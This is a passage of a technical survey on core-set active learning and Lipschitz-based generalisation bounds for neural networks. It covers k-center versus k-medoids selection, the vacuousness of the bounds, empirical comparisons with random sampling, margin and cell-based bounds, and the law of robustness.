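K-medoids minimises the mean distance from an image to its nearest labelled image, whereas k-center minimises the largest such distance. The two methods can choose very different images to label. Suppose a pool of 100 images lies along a line, with one labelled image at 0, one unlabelled image at −15 and the other 98 at 10. Greedy k-center labels the image at −15, which reduces the radius from 15 to 10 but barely changes the mean distance, from 9.95 to 9.8. Greedy k-medoids labels an image at 10, which leaves the radius at 15 but reduces the mean distance to 0.15.

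### The VGG-16 experiments

Sener and Savarese tested k-center selection on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They started each experiment from a small random set of labelled images, trained VGG-16 from scratch after every round of labelling, and averaged the results over five starting sets.

Core-set selection was more accurate than every alternative on all three datasets. Its lead was largest when the network also learned from the unlabelled images. The paper attributes this to better features, which make distances more meaningful.

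The alternatives that label the images the network is least sure about did worse than random sampling, as did a version that used the true loss of every unlabelled image, which is unknown in practice. Sener and Savarese attribute this to the large batches, arguing that the most uncertain images resemble one another, so labelling thousands of them at once leaves much of the pool unexplored.

These experiments support k-center as a selection method but do not test the theorem, because Sener and Savarese never compute $K_l$, $K_\eta$ or the resulting bound.

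### The distance and the missing constant

For a fixed network, the selection with the smallest radius δ has the smallest bound, whatever the constants are. But training on each selection produces a different network with its own $K_l$, so a selection with a smaller δ can have a larger bound if its $K_l$ is larger.

Lemma 1 bounds the change in loss by the distance between two input images, but in their experiments Sener and Savarese measured distances between the activations of the network's final fully connected layer.

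The theorem still holds for this distance, and the lemma becomes unnecessary. If the activations are the logits, $K_l$ is 1/2 for the 2-norm loss and √2 for cross-entropy, regardless of the earlier layers. If the activations come from the layer before the logits, $K_l$ is at most the corresponding value times the spectral norm of the last weight matrix. Both constants are likely to be far smaller than the product bound for the whole network.

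$K_\eta$ then becomes the difficulty. A network trained on few labels may give almost the same activations to a cat and a dog, so the label probabilities change a lot over a tiny distance. If the activations are identical, no finite $K_\eta$ exists.

The activations also change with each round of training. k-center minimises the radius measured in the previous network's layer, but the theorem applies to the network trained after the new labels arrive. Equilbey shows that one may measure the radius in the new network's layer instead, but k-center did not minimise that radius.

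### The zero-loss assumption

The theorem assumes zero loss on each labelled image for the label it received. The last step of the proof uses the stronger condition that the expected loss is zero, meaning that the loss is zero for every label the image could have received. The two conditions are equivalent when an image has only one possible label.

Equilbey gives an example with random labels in which the weaker condition is not enough. A fair coin toss gives each image in the pool one of two labels. One image is labelled, and the classifier predicts that label for every image, so its loss on the labelled image is zero under the 0–1 error.

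The loss for a fixed label is the same for every image, and so are the label probabilities. Both Lipschitz constants are therefore zero, and only the chance term of the bound remains. For 10,000 images and γ = 0.05, that term is 0.012, but the classifier is wrong on about half the pool. The proof excludes this case because the labelled image could equally have received the other label, for which the loss is 1.

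Since a softmax classifier never reaches zero loss, the assumption failed in all of Equilbey's experiments.

### A bound with the mean distance

Equilbey derives a better bound from the same proof by making two changes. The loss on the labelled images stays in the formula instead of being set to zero, and each pool image keeps its own distance to the nearest labelled image. If every labelled image has only one possible label, then with probability at least 1 − γ,

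$$\text{pool loss}\ \le\ \text{weighted labelled loss}+(K_l+K_\eta L)\,\bar d+L\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{2N}} .$$

Here $\bar d$ is the mean distance from the pool images to their nearest labelled images. The weighted labelled loss counts each labelled image once for every pool image, including itself, that has it as the nearest labelled image.

The bound no longer depends on the number of classes. If a labelled image is certainly a cat, an image at distance d from it has some other label with probability at most $K_\eta d$. Multiplying this probability by the full loss L covers all the other labels at once, so the proof doesn't need a separate term for each class.

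Even when labels are uncertain, the factor C in the original theorem can be halved. The label probabilities sum to 1, so when they change, the total increase equals the total decrease, and only the increases can raise the expected loss.

For the earlier example with ten classes, suppose that the radius is 0.1, the mean distance is 0.05 and the labelled loss is zero.

| Bound, without the chance term | Value |
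|---|---|
| Original theorem | 1.2 |
| With the factor C halved | 0.7 |
| Without C, using the radius | 0.3 |
| Without C, using the mean distance | 0.15 |

When labels are certain, the factor C in Sener and Savarese's bound comes from a loose step in the proof. This weakens their claim that the factor explains the smaller gains on CIFAR-100.

If the labels of the whole pool are known, the label probabilities are unnecessary. Equilbey calls the share of pool images whose nearest labelled image has a different label the impurity. It is also the error rate on the pool of the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each image the label of its nearest labelled one. The pool loss and the weighted labelled loss then differ by at most

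$$K_l\,\bar d_{\text{same}}+L\times\text{impurity},$$

where $\bar d_{\text{same}}$ adds up the distances only for images that share their nearest neighbour's label, and divides by N. This cell bound always holds, without any assumption about probability or zero loss. But nobody can compute it before labelling the pool, so it cannot guide the selection.

### When the bounds can be informative

Let Δ be the smallest distance between two pool images with different labels, and suppose every image has only one possible label. Between the two closest such images, the probability of a label falls from 1 to 0 over a distance Δ, so $K_\eta$ must be at least 1/Δ. The same reasoning gave a lower bound for the Lipschitz constant of the loss.

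With this value of $K_\eta$, the original bound is at least LCδ/Δ, so it can be below L, the largest possible loss, only if δ is less than Δ/C. For ten classes, the distance from every pool image to its nearest labelled image must be less than a tenth of the distance between the closest pair of images from different classes.

Without the factor C, the radius only has to be less than Δ. But then every image has the same class as its nearest labelled image, so the nearest-neighbour rule already labels the whole pool correctly and a bound on the network's loss is of little use.

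The mean-distance version requires a mean distance below Δ. This is less demanding than the version that uses the radius, because a few isolated images can keep the radius large while the mean is small. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the bound also grows with the Lipschitz constant of the loss.

Equilbey measured these thresholds for 1,297 digit images of 64 pixels each and for 2,000 images from MNIST, a larger collection of handwritten digits. The table shows the percentage of the pool that needs labels.

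| Pool and distance | Δ | Radius below Δ, any selection (at least) | Radius below Δ, greedy k-center | Mean distance below Δ, greedy k-medoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, pixels | 1.22 | 3.3 | 53.9 | 6.9 |
| MNIST, pixels | 3.78 | 18.7 | 89.5 | 27.8 |
| MNIST, cosine distance | 0.46 | 8.6 | 88.8 | 20.8 |
| MNIST, random features | 1.06 | 40.4 | 93.3 | 35.8 |
| MNIST, features learned from 100 labels | 3.34 | 28.5 | 87.8 | 28.1 |
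| MNIST, features learned from 20,000 labels | 4.04 | 30.1 | 88.0 | 27.7 |

In pixel distance, k-center has to label about 700 of the 1,297 digits and 1,790 of the 2,000 MNIST images before its radius falls below the class separation. The stricter threshold Δ/C is 0.12 for the digits. Their two closest images are 0.33 apart, so reaching that threshold requires labelling the entire pool. MNIST also requires this under every distance in the table.

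Better features barely help k-center here, probably because Δ depends on the single closest pair, so one 4 that looks like a 9 can set the threshold for the whole pool.

### How large the bounds were

In the main experiments, Equilbey started with 20 labelled images, added 8 to 128 more, and trained a classifier with one weighted layer. The loss was 1 minus the probability of the correct class, so it could not exceed 1. The original bound exceeded 10 in every run on the image pools.

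The cell bound is loose mainly because of its Lipschitz term. With 148 MNIST images chosen by k-center in pixel distance, the average loss was 0.40 on the pool and 0.08 on the labelled images after weighting. The bound on this difference of 0.32 was 3.97, of which the Lipschitz term contributed 3.67 and the impurity 0.30.

This classifier has only one weighted layer, and its constant is exact, so multiplying the constants of several layers cannot explain the excess. The constant is the steepest slope of the loss, which occurs where two classes tie. The bound applies this slope over the whole distance between two images, even though a loss between 0 and 1 cannot keep rising at that rate. A local constant would be smaller, but Equilbey did not compute one.

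### Whether a smaller radius gives a smaller gap

A vacuous bound could still be a good guide if selections with a smaller radius also had a smaller gap. Equilbey tested this by comparing pairs of selections made by random sampling, k-center and k-medoids from the same pool, with the same starting images and budget. The misalignment is the share of pairs in which the selection with the smaller radius has the larger gap, with ties counting as half. It is 0 if the radius is a perfect guide and about 1/2 if the radius gives no consistent information about which gap is smaller.

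The radius did not consistently predict the gap. On the digits, selections with a smaller radius also had a smaller gap at the larger budgets. This relationship tended to reverse in MNIST pixel distance and on a third pool of points from two overlapping classes.

One reason is that k-center reduces the largest distance by labelling isolated images, as in the example with 98 images at one point. On MNIST, its mean distance was larger than random sampling's. On some pools, the mean distance followed the gap better than the radius did, but neither did so consistently.

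The gap is also an imperfect target because it can shrink when the loss on the labelled images rises, without any improvement on the rest of the pool. Equilbey found that this training loss explained why the gap differed between k-center and random sampling on the digits and the overlapping classes.

The accuracy results favour k-medoids. With 148 labels and pixel distances, its test error was 3.1 percentage points lower than random sampling's on the digits and 4.4 points lower on MNIST. It also beat random sampling on MNIST under all eight distances tested. k-center did worse than random sampling under the four distances not learned from labels. On the overlapping classes, the choice of method made little difference.

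Sener and Savarese had instead found that clustering-based selection was ineffective. They suggest that cluster centres lie in regions that the initial random images already cover. The results may differ because their baseline labels the centres of new clusters, while Equilbey's greedy version accounts for the images already labelled. The networks and budgets also differed greatly.

Equilbey repeated the test with a small network, retrained after each of five rounds of labelling, and measured distances in its hidden layer. This time k-center beat random sampling on MNIST at every budget, but a smaller radius still did not consistently mean a smaller gap. No bound that could be computed without the pool's labels was informative. The cell bound on the pool loss was informative in 195 of 750 runs on the digits and in two runs on MNIST.

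These experiments used small pools, at most 148 labels, and networks with at most one hidden layer. Results may differ for deep convolutional networks with thousands of labels, the setting of the original paper. The thresholds for an informative bound depend only on the labelled pool, so anyone can compute them for a larger benchmark.

### Covering part of the pool

With few labels, k-center needs a large radius to cover every image, and much of the labelling budget goes to outliers. In *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens*, Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues (2022) propose ProbCover, which fixes the radius and covers as much of the pool as possible.

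Their analysis uses the nearest-neighbour rule instead of a trained network, so it needs no Lipschitz constant. For a radius δ, the coverage is the probability that a new image lies within δ of a labelled one. The purity is the probability that every image within δ of a randomly drawn image has the same label as that image. The nearest-neighbour rule can fail only if the new image is uncovered or its surroundings are impure, so

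$$\text{error}\ \le\ (1-\text{coverage})+(1-\text{purity}).$$

With a coverage of 60% and a purity of 95%, the error is at most 45%. Raising δ increases the coverage but lowers the purity. k-center requires full coverage and minimises δ under that constraint. With a small budget, δ remains so large that the purity is low and the bound is vacuous.

ProbCover starts from features that a network learned without labels. To choose the ball radius δ, it groups the images into as many clusters as there are classes and takes the largest δ for which at least 95% of the balls contain images from only one cluster. It then repeatedly labels the image whose ball contains the most uncovered images. This greedy method covers at least 63% as many images as the best possible selection of the same size.

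Yehuda and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 at three budgets.

| Labelled images | Result |
|---|---|
| 100 | ProbCover beats k-center |
| 1,000 at random, then 1,000 selected | only ProbCover clearly beats random sampling |
| 5,000 at random, then 5,000 selected | k-center beats random sampling, and ProbCover helps least |

The last row follows Sener and Savarese's setup and agrees with their result that k-center helps when labels are plentiful. ProbCover depends heavily on good features, and its accuracy fell sharply when it used pixel distances.

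### Comparisons with random sampling

Other researchers have found smaller gains from core-set selection than Sener and Savarese did, partly because they trained the random-sampling baseline better. In *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks*, Munjal, Hayat and colleagues (2020) compared selection methods, including the greedy version of k-center, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained VGG-16 networks 25 times for each method, and no method's accuracy differed significantly from random sampling's.

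According to Munjal and colleagues, random sampling in the original core-set paper reached 74% accuracy with 40% of CIFAR-10 labelled. Their own random baseline reached 82.6%, and 89.7% after they added random changes to the training images and averaged the network's weights over time. On CIFAR-100, they put the original core-set result at about 55% and that paper's random baseline at 48%. Their own random baseline reached at least 54.6% with the same additions, so better training improved accuracy about as much as core-set selection had.

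They also ran the methods once on ImageNet. With a quarter of the images labelled, core-set selection scored 69.5% and random sampling 69.1% with the improved training. With ordinary training, random sampling scored 66.2% and core-set selection 65.6%. These differences are too small to establish from single runs.

*An Empirical Study on the Efficacy of Deep Active Learning* (2022) reports differences from random sampling of −1.15 on MNIST, +0.26 on traffic signs, +0.57 on Tiny-ImageNet, +0.95 on CIFAR-10 and +2.07 on CIFAR-100. A method that also trained on the unlabelled images gained 5.8 on CIFAR-10 and 8.1 on CIFAR-100, so training on them helped more than choosing which images to label.

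Active learning may help more when class sizes are unequal, because random sampling finds few examples of rare classes. In *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation*, Lüth, Bungert and colleagues (2023) found larger gains from active learning on imbalanced datasets. Munjal and colleagues had seen no such benefit on an artificially imbalanced CIFAR-100.

Core-set selection was also unreliable in the tests by Lüth and colleagues. It failed on one imbalanced dataset, MIO-TCD, when they started with few labels and a network pretrained without labels. BADGE, which selects varied images that the network is uncertain about, never did worse than random sampling.

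The clearest recent success for core-set selection is in sound recordings. McEwen, Kurinchi-Vendhan and colleagues (2026), in *BioDCASE*, describe a competition in which methods chose 500 five-second clips to label from recordings of birds and whales. All methods trained only a small classifier, using the same fixed features from a pretrained network. Each score below is the classifier's precision averaged over the labelling process, and higher is better.

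| Recordings | Random sampling | k-center |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, High Sierra Nevada | 0.374 | 0.531 |
| Birds, Hawai'i | 0.333 | 0.394 |
| Birds, Pennsylvania | 0.433 | 0.453 |
| Antarctic whales | 0.465 | 0.477 |
| Average | 0.401 | 0.464 |

k-center was the best of the organisers' four baselines. Seven of the ten competition entries beat it, and the best scored 0.507 by combining distance with uncertainty. The gain was largest on the Sierra recordings, which average only about one labelled species for every two clips. Random sampling may waste many labels there on clips without any birds, though the competition did not test this explanation.

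Evidence from medical images is weaker. *A comprehensive survey on deep active learning in medical image analysis* (2023) tested core-set selection on photographs of skin lesions, with very unequal class sizes, and found that it beat uncertainty methods when there were few labels. But its scores rose and fell between rounds, with standard deviations of up to 0.09, so the ranking is uncertain.

The choice of distance also affects the results. Chilamkur and Hochbaum (2026), in *Diversity-Based Active Learning*, ran greedy k-center with several distances and a random-forest classifier. Distances between predicted class probabilities, weighted by the classifier's uncertainty, often worked best. The original method does not use this uncertainty.

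In *k-Volume*, Tron, Celisse and colleagues (2026) sample images at random, favouring those whose nearest neighbours are far away, instead of searching for a cover. This spreads the labels more evenly without always choosing the most isolated image. Their method beat core-set selection on several real datasets and took less computation.

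## Using the constant to predict error on new images

The generalisation gap is the difference between a network's average loss on new images and its average loss on its training images. If the gap is small, a low training loss guarantees good predictions on new images from the same source.

A valid bound on the gap can be vacuous and still rank networks correctly by their test error. Proving that a bound is valid doesn't show that it is informative or that it ranks networks usefully, so each of these needs separate evidence.

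### Why the constant is not enough

A network can have a small Lipschitz constant, zero loss on every training image and the highest possible loss on almost every new one. Suppose the loss on an image is K times its distance to the nearest training image, capped at 1. This loss has Lipschitz constant K, is zero on the training set and equals 1 on every image more than 1/K from every training image. The constant limits how fast the loss rises with distance from the training images, but it does not limit that distance for new images.

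A 1-Lipschitz network fitted random CIFAR-100 labels with 99.96% accuracy. Its accuracy on new images would be about 1%, because no network can predict new random labels better than chance.

Luo and colleagues bound the generalisation gap by √2 K times the largest 1-norm of any training image, up to a fixed factor. This is only an upper bound, though they write that the gap itself is proportional to the Lipschitz constant. The bound does not shrink as the training set grows. For 32-by-32 colour images with values between 0 and 1, the 1-norm can reach 3,072, so √2 K times the 1-norm can exceed 4,000 even when K = 1.

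A useful bound must also account for how densely the training images fill the input space, or for how many different networks training could have produced.

### Cutting the input space into cells

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, divide the space of labelled images into N cells before seeing the training data. Suppose that the loss on any image differs by at most ε from the loss on any training image in the same cell, and that the loss lies between 0 and L. For n independent training images, with probability at least 1 − γ,

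$$|\text{expected loss}-\text{training loss}|\ \le\ \varepsilon+L\sqrt{\frac{2N\ln 2+2\ln(1/\gamma)}{n}} .$$

If all the images in a cell have the same label and no two are more than w apart, a loss with Lipschitz constant K differs by at most Kw between any two of them, so ε = Kw.

If each cell's share of the training images equaled its probability, replacing every new image with a training image from the same cell would change the average loss by at most ε. In practice the shares differ from the probabilities by chance, and the second term of the formula accounts for this difference. The total difference is small only if every possible group of cells contains roughly its expected share of the training images. The term contains N ln 2 because there are 2ᴺ such groups.

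Xu and Mannor apply this to fully connected networks using the weight sum α. They measure inputs in the max norm, which is the correct norm for α, so their example avoids the error in the later Lemma 1. The number of neurons in a layer affects their ε only through α.

### How the number of cells grows

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and each cell is 0.1 wide in every direction. An image with d values then needs 10ᵈ cells per class. The table uses ten classes, 50,000 training images, γ = 0.05 and the 2-norm loss, which never exceeds √2.

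| Values per image | Cells | Chance term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 100,000 | 2.4 |
| 64 (8 by 8 greyscale) | 10⁶⁵ | 2.4 × 10³⁰ |
| 3,072 (32 by 32 colour) | 10³⁰⁷³ | 2.4 × 10¹⁵³⁴ |

The bound is already vacuous for images with four pixels. Wider cells do not solve the problem, because splitting each pixel's range in half still gives about 10⁹²⁵ cells per class for a small colour photograph and raises ε to K/2 in the max norm.

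With one cell per class, the chance term falls to 0.03 but ε becomes K. The distance between classes makes K at least √2 in the max norm, so the bound is vacuous for any network that fits its training data perfectly.

Certificates can remove ε from the bound. If a training image has a certified radius larger than the cell width w, the network predicts the same class throughout that image's cell, so the 0–1 error is constant there. Xu and Mannor prove a version that requires this for only some of the training images and adds the fraction of the others to the bound. The chance term, which depends on N, stays the same.

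They also prove that a learning method generalises if and only if it satisfies a weaker condition, which they call weak robustness. This condition compares average losses over whole sets of images, so a network with a large Lipschitz constant can still generalise well.

### Bounds that depend on the data

Most cells contain no training images. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, use this to replace the chance term by

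$$L\left((\sqrt2+1)\sqrt{\frac{T\ln(2N/\gamma)}{n}}+\frac{2T\ln(2N/\gamma)}{n}\right),$$

where T is the number of occupied cells and L is the largest loss of the trained network. N now appears only inside a logarithm. On every image collection they tested, T was far smaller than N.

This is still not enough for photographs if the cells divide up the pixel values. With the 10³⁰⁷³ cells in the table, the logarithm is about 7,080, and the chance term would be 1.19 L even if all 50,000 images fell into one cell.

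Kawaguchi and colleagues also tried coarser cells based on three random combinations of the pixel values. About 60,000 images occupied fewer than 30 of the 100 cells. They describe their bound as significantly tighter here too, but the constants can make their term larger than the older one. With 29 occupied cells and γ = 0.05, their term is 0.16 L and the older one is 0.05 L for the same L. Their term is smaller only if at most two cells are occupied. Images in the same coarse cell can also differ greatly, so a Lipschitz constant no longer gives a small ε.

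Than, Phan and Vu (2024) point out in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* that the bound can be vacuous even for the best possible classifier. For the 0–1 error, ε is 1, which makes the bound vacuous, if any cell contains both a correctly classified training image and an image that the network would misclassify. This can happen with the best possible classifier when classes overlap, because it still makes some mistakes.

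Than and colleagues solve this by giving each cell its own ε and averaging these values, weighted by each cell's share of the training images. If cells with ε = 1 hold 2% of the training images and ε is 0 elsewhere, the average is 0.02 instead of 1. They report that two of their bounds are often informative for networks trained on ImageNet.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) gives cell-based error bounds below 100% for all 30 ImageNet networks it tests, using only the 1.28 million training images. Such bounds are informative, but they may still be far above the true error. Cells based on the features of a pretrained ResNet-18 gave consistently tighter bounds than cells with random centres in pixel space.

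### Dividing by the margin

Bartlett and colleagues limit the set of possible networks instead of dividing up the input space. Choose a margin τ above zero. With probability at least 1 − γ, the test error is at most the share of training images with a margin of τ or less, plus a term of order

$$\frac{b\,R}{\tau\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{n}},$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here b is the typical 2-norm of a training image (the root mean square, to be exact). R is the product of the layers' spectral norms, times a correction factor:

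$$R=\prod_i\|W_i\|_2\;\left(\sum_i\Big(\frac{a_i}{\|W_i\|_2}\Big)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

$a_i$ is the sum, over the neurons in layer $i$, of the 2-norm of each neuron's incoming weights. For residual networks, one first subtracts the identity matrix from each weight matrix, so $R$ measures how far the layers are from passing their input through unchanged. Each overlapping max-pooling layer multiplies $R$ by its own constant.

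The correction factor is necessary because the weights depend on the training data. The bound has to hold for every network with similar norms, so the proof counts the noticeably different ones. It replaces each weight matrix with a nearby one from a finite list and uses the spectral norms of the later layers to bound the effect on the output.

The ratio of K to the margin τ is more meaningful than K alone, because rescaling the logits multiplies K and every margin by the same factor. An image with margin τ has a certified radius of τ/(√2 K), so a network does well on this part of the bound if most of its training images have large certified radii.

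### AlexNet with true and random labels

Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the true labels and once with random ones, without weight decay or batch normalisation. They compared the product of the spectral norms with the excess risk (test error minus training error).

The product and the excess risk were closely related, and both were higher for random labels. The 2-norm of the weights showed no such relationship. But the product kept growing after the excess risk had levelled off. Even after a network classifies the training set correctly, larger logits reduce the cross-entropy, so the weights and margins keep increasing. Dividing the product by the margins removed this growth.

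The margins alone do not separate the two networks either. Their distributions looked similar for true and random labels, but after the researchers divided the margins by R and the size of the data, those for random labels were clearly smaller.

The same measure correctly ranked MNIST as much easier than CIFAR-10. But it also ranked CIFAR-100 as about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels, although networks can learn only CIFAR-100. So the measure ranks datasets only roughly. The evidence within a training run is also limited, because many quantities rise together.

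### How large the bounds are

A rough calculation shows that the margin bound is far from informative. In a network with five layers of 1,024 neurons, He initialisation gives each layer a spectral norm of 2.8 and each neuron's incoming weights a 2-norm of about √2, so R is about a million. If b and τ are both 10 and there are 60,000 training images, the first term of the bound is about 4,200. Bringing it below 1 would take about a trillion images.

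Parameter-counting bounds avoid the product of norms. According to Nong and Ledent (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, these bounds depend mainly on the depth and number of weights, and only logarithmically on the norms. Nong and Ledent improve them for sparse networks, in which many weights are zero. For depth D and S non-zero weights, their bound on the gap is of order

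$$\sqrt{\frac{D\,S}{n}} ,$$

again without logarithmic factors. A convolutional filter counts once, however many positions it covers. VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 has about 15.2 million weights, so if none are zero the bound is about 70. To bring it below 1 with 50,000 images, all but about 3,100 of the weights would have to be zero.

Trained weights are more often small than exactly zero. Nong and Ledent therefore split each layer's weights into a few large ones, which they count, and many small ones, which they bound by a norm. A number p between 0 and 1 controls the split. If every layer uses the same p, their bound for convolutional networks raises the product of spectral norms to the power p/(p + 2). At p = 1 this is a cube root, which would reduce a product of 10²⁷ to 10⁹. As p approaches zero, the product disappears and the bound depends on the number of non-zero weights. Another version of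 the bound replaces the earlier layers' norms with the measured size of the activations.

Truong (2022), in *On Rademacher Complexity-based Generalization Bounds for Deep Learning*, reports informative bounds for convolutional networks on MNIST when the number of classes is small. Rademacher complexity measures how well the networks in a set can match random signs attached to the training images. For inputs with d values between −1 and 1, Truong bounds it by

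$$2\min_{p\ge1}\left(\frac{d+1}{n}\right)^{1/p}\prod_i\|W_i\|_p .$$

This formula fails for some p below 2. One counterexample is the class of networks with a single layer and one output, inputs whose entries are all 1 or −1, and weights between −1 and 1, so that the layer's norm for p = 1 is at most 1. The true complexity is then about 0.8(d + 1)/√n, but the formula with p = 1 gives 2(d + 1)/n, which is smaller for any realistic n. The numerical results are therefore reliable only if they come from values of p for which the formula holds.

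For the 60,000 MNIST images and p = 2, the formula gives a complexity of about 0.23 times the product of the spectral norms. The product would have to be below about 4 to keep the complexity below 1. The full bound also multiplies the complexity by a factor that grows with the number of classes.

### Bounds that grow with more data

More training data normally reduces the test error, so a useful bound on that error should fall too. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found bounds that rose instead. They trained five-layer fully connected networks on MNIST subsets of different sizes, updating the weights after each image and stopping when 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10.

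| Quantity | Growth with the number of images n |
|---|---|
| Test error | falls as n^−0.43 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | rises at least as fast as n^0.4 |
| Product of spectral norms | rises in proportion to n |
| Bartlett and colleagues' bound, and a similar one | rise at least as fast as n^0.68 |

At these rates, ten times as much data reduces the test error by a factor of 2.7 but raises the bounds by a factor of at least 4.8, so the bounds would rank the networks in the wrong order. Changing the margin in the formula did not help, but using a larger batch of images for each training update reduced the problem.

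### The limits of uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter traced the problem to uniform convergence, the method behind nearly all these bounds. A uniform convergence bound limits the difference between training and test error for every network in a set at once. They proved that in some settings any such bound is nearly vacuous, even if the set contains only networks that training can produce and that have low test error.

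A simplified linear example shows how this can happen. Each input is a signal that depends on its label, plus random noise in very many dimensions. One step of gradient descent from zero weights produces a classifier whose weights are the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label of 1 or −1. The inputs are scaled so that they contribute the following amounts towards the correct label.

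| Input | Signal | Noise | Total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training input | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | correct |
| New input | 0.5 | about 0 | about 0.5 | correct |
| Training input with its noise reversed | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | wrong |

The classifier is right on almost all new inputs but wrong on every training input once that input's noise is reversed. Reversing all the noise in any training set gives a second set that was equally likely to occur. A classifier trained on this second set has low test error but is wrong on the whole original set. A uniform convergence bound for the original set must also cover this classifier, whose test error and error on the original set differ by almost 1, so the bound must be close to 1.

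The example relies on a training error far above the test error, which is harmless in practice. A one-sided bound, which limits only how far the test error can exceed the training error, would not have to cover this case. Nagarajan and Kolter note that nearly all existing bounds of this kind are two-sided, and they prove a similar failure for PAC-Bayesian bounds, which are usually one-sided. They also say that uniform convergence may still work for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

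Truong presents the MNIST bounds as evidence that uniform convergence can succeed, and describes Nagarajan and Kolter's result as coming from an evaluation of two existing bounds. That description fits their experiments, but their proof covers every two-sided bound in the settings they construct. An informative bound for MNIST would not contradict the proof, which does not show that uniform convergence fails for every dataset.

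Khromov and Singh suggest rebuilding the bounds around the effective Lipschitz constant, which measures sensitivity only on and near real data. This would avoid most of the looseness of the product bound, but it would still require a proof that a constant measured on the training images holds for new ones. In *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), Nagarajan instead estimates the test error from unlabelled data, without any measure of complexity. The abstract describes the estimates as remarkably precise.

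### Double descent and label noise

Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100 to test whether the Lipschitz constant follows the test loss as network size changes. The test loss showed double descent, in which it rises up to the interpolation threshold, where the network is just large enough to fit the training set, and then falls again as the network gets wider.

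The product bound, the largest Jacobian norm on the training images and the average Jacobian norm all rose and fell with the test loss. Similar trends appeared for fully connected networks, vision transformers and other datasets, although the transformers have no product bound. Even a very loose bound can therefore rank networks of different widths roughly correctly by test loss.

Part of this agreement may come from the scale of the logits. Scaling up the logits increases both the Lipschitz constant and the cross-entropy on misclassified images, but doesn't change the number of errors. The test loss would then correlate more strongly with the constant than the error rate does.

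Khromov and Singh also give a theoretical upper bound on the variance of a network's output between random starting weights. The bound is a multiple of the squared Lipschitz constants, plus a fixed term. Because it is only an upper bound, a large constant does not prove that the variance or the test loss is large.

The constant stops predicting error on new images when the labels are very noisy. Networks of different widths were trained on CIFAR-10 with 0% to 100% of the labels shuffled. As the noise increased, the largest Jacobian norm first rose, because the network had to fit conflicting labels on similar images, then fell once there was too much noise for the network to memorise. In the extreme case, a network that cannot fit random labels of 1 and −1 does best by always predicting 0, which gives it a Lipschitz constant of 0 but no ability to predict.

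A small constant can therefore mean either that the network has learned a smooth rule or that it has learned very little. The training loss distinguishes the two cases. Wider networks fitted random labels more smoothly than narrower ones, even though random labels contain no rule to learn.

### The law of robustness

A network that fits noisy labels can have a small Lipschitz constant only if it has enough parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting data smoothly takes about d times as many parameters as merely fitting it, where d is the number of input values. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) gives the lower bound as

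$$K\ \ge\ c\,\varepsilon\,\sqrt{\frac{n\,d}{P}}$$

for n training examples and P parameters. Here ε measures how far the training loss falls below the level of the noise in the labels, and c is a fixed constant. The inputs have a length of about 1.

For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million. With the 15.2 million weights of VGG-16, √(nd/p) is about 3.2, where p is the number of parameters. It falls to 1 only when p reaches 154 million. These figures show how the bound scales but do not give a minimum for K, because c and ε are unknown.

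This result is a lower bound on K, so it can't guarantee a low test error. But it implies that a network with few parameters and a small K cannot fit the noise in its labels, which makes its low training loss more trustworthy. Bubeck and Sellke therefore also interpret their theorem as an improved generalisation bound for smooth functions. The theorem is consistent with Khromov and Singh's finding that the constant falls as networks grow beyond the interpolation threshold, but it does not show that training will find a smooth solution.

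The factor d depends on isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant on most of the data. High-dimensional normal distributions have this property, and the theorem also covers mixtures of them. It is less clear whether photographs have it. Without this assumption, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* gives a bound of order √(n/P), which is only about 0.06 for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10.

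*Does Order Matter* (2026) says that later work extended the law from squared error to a family of losses that includes common classification losses. The paper also lists a bound of order n^(1/d) for any bounded distribution of inputs. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.004, and it would still be below 1.01 with a billion images.
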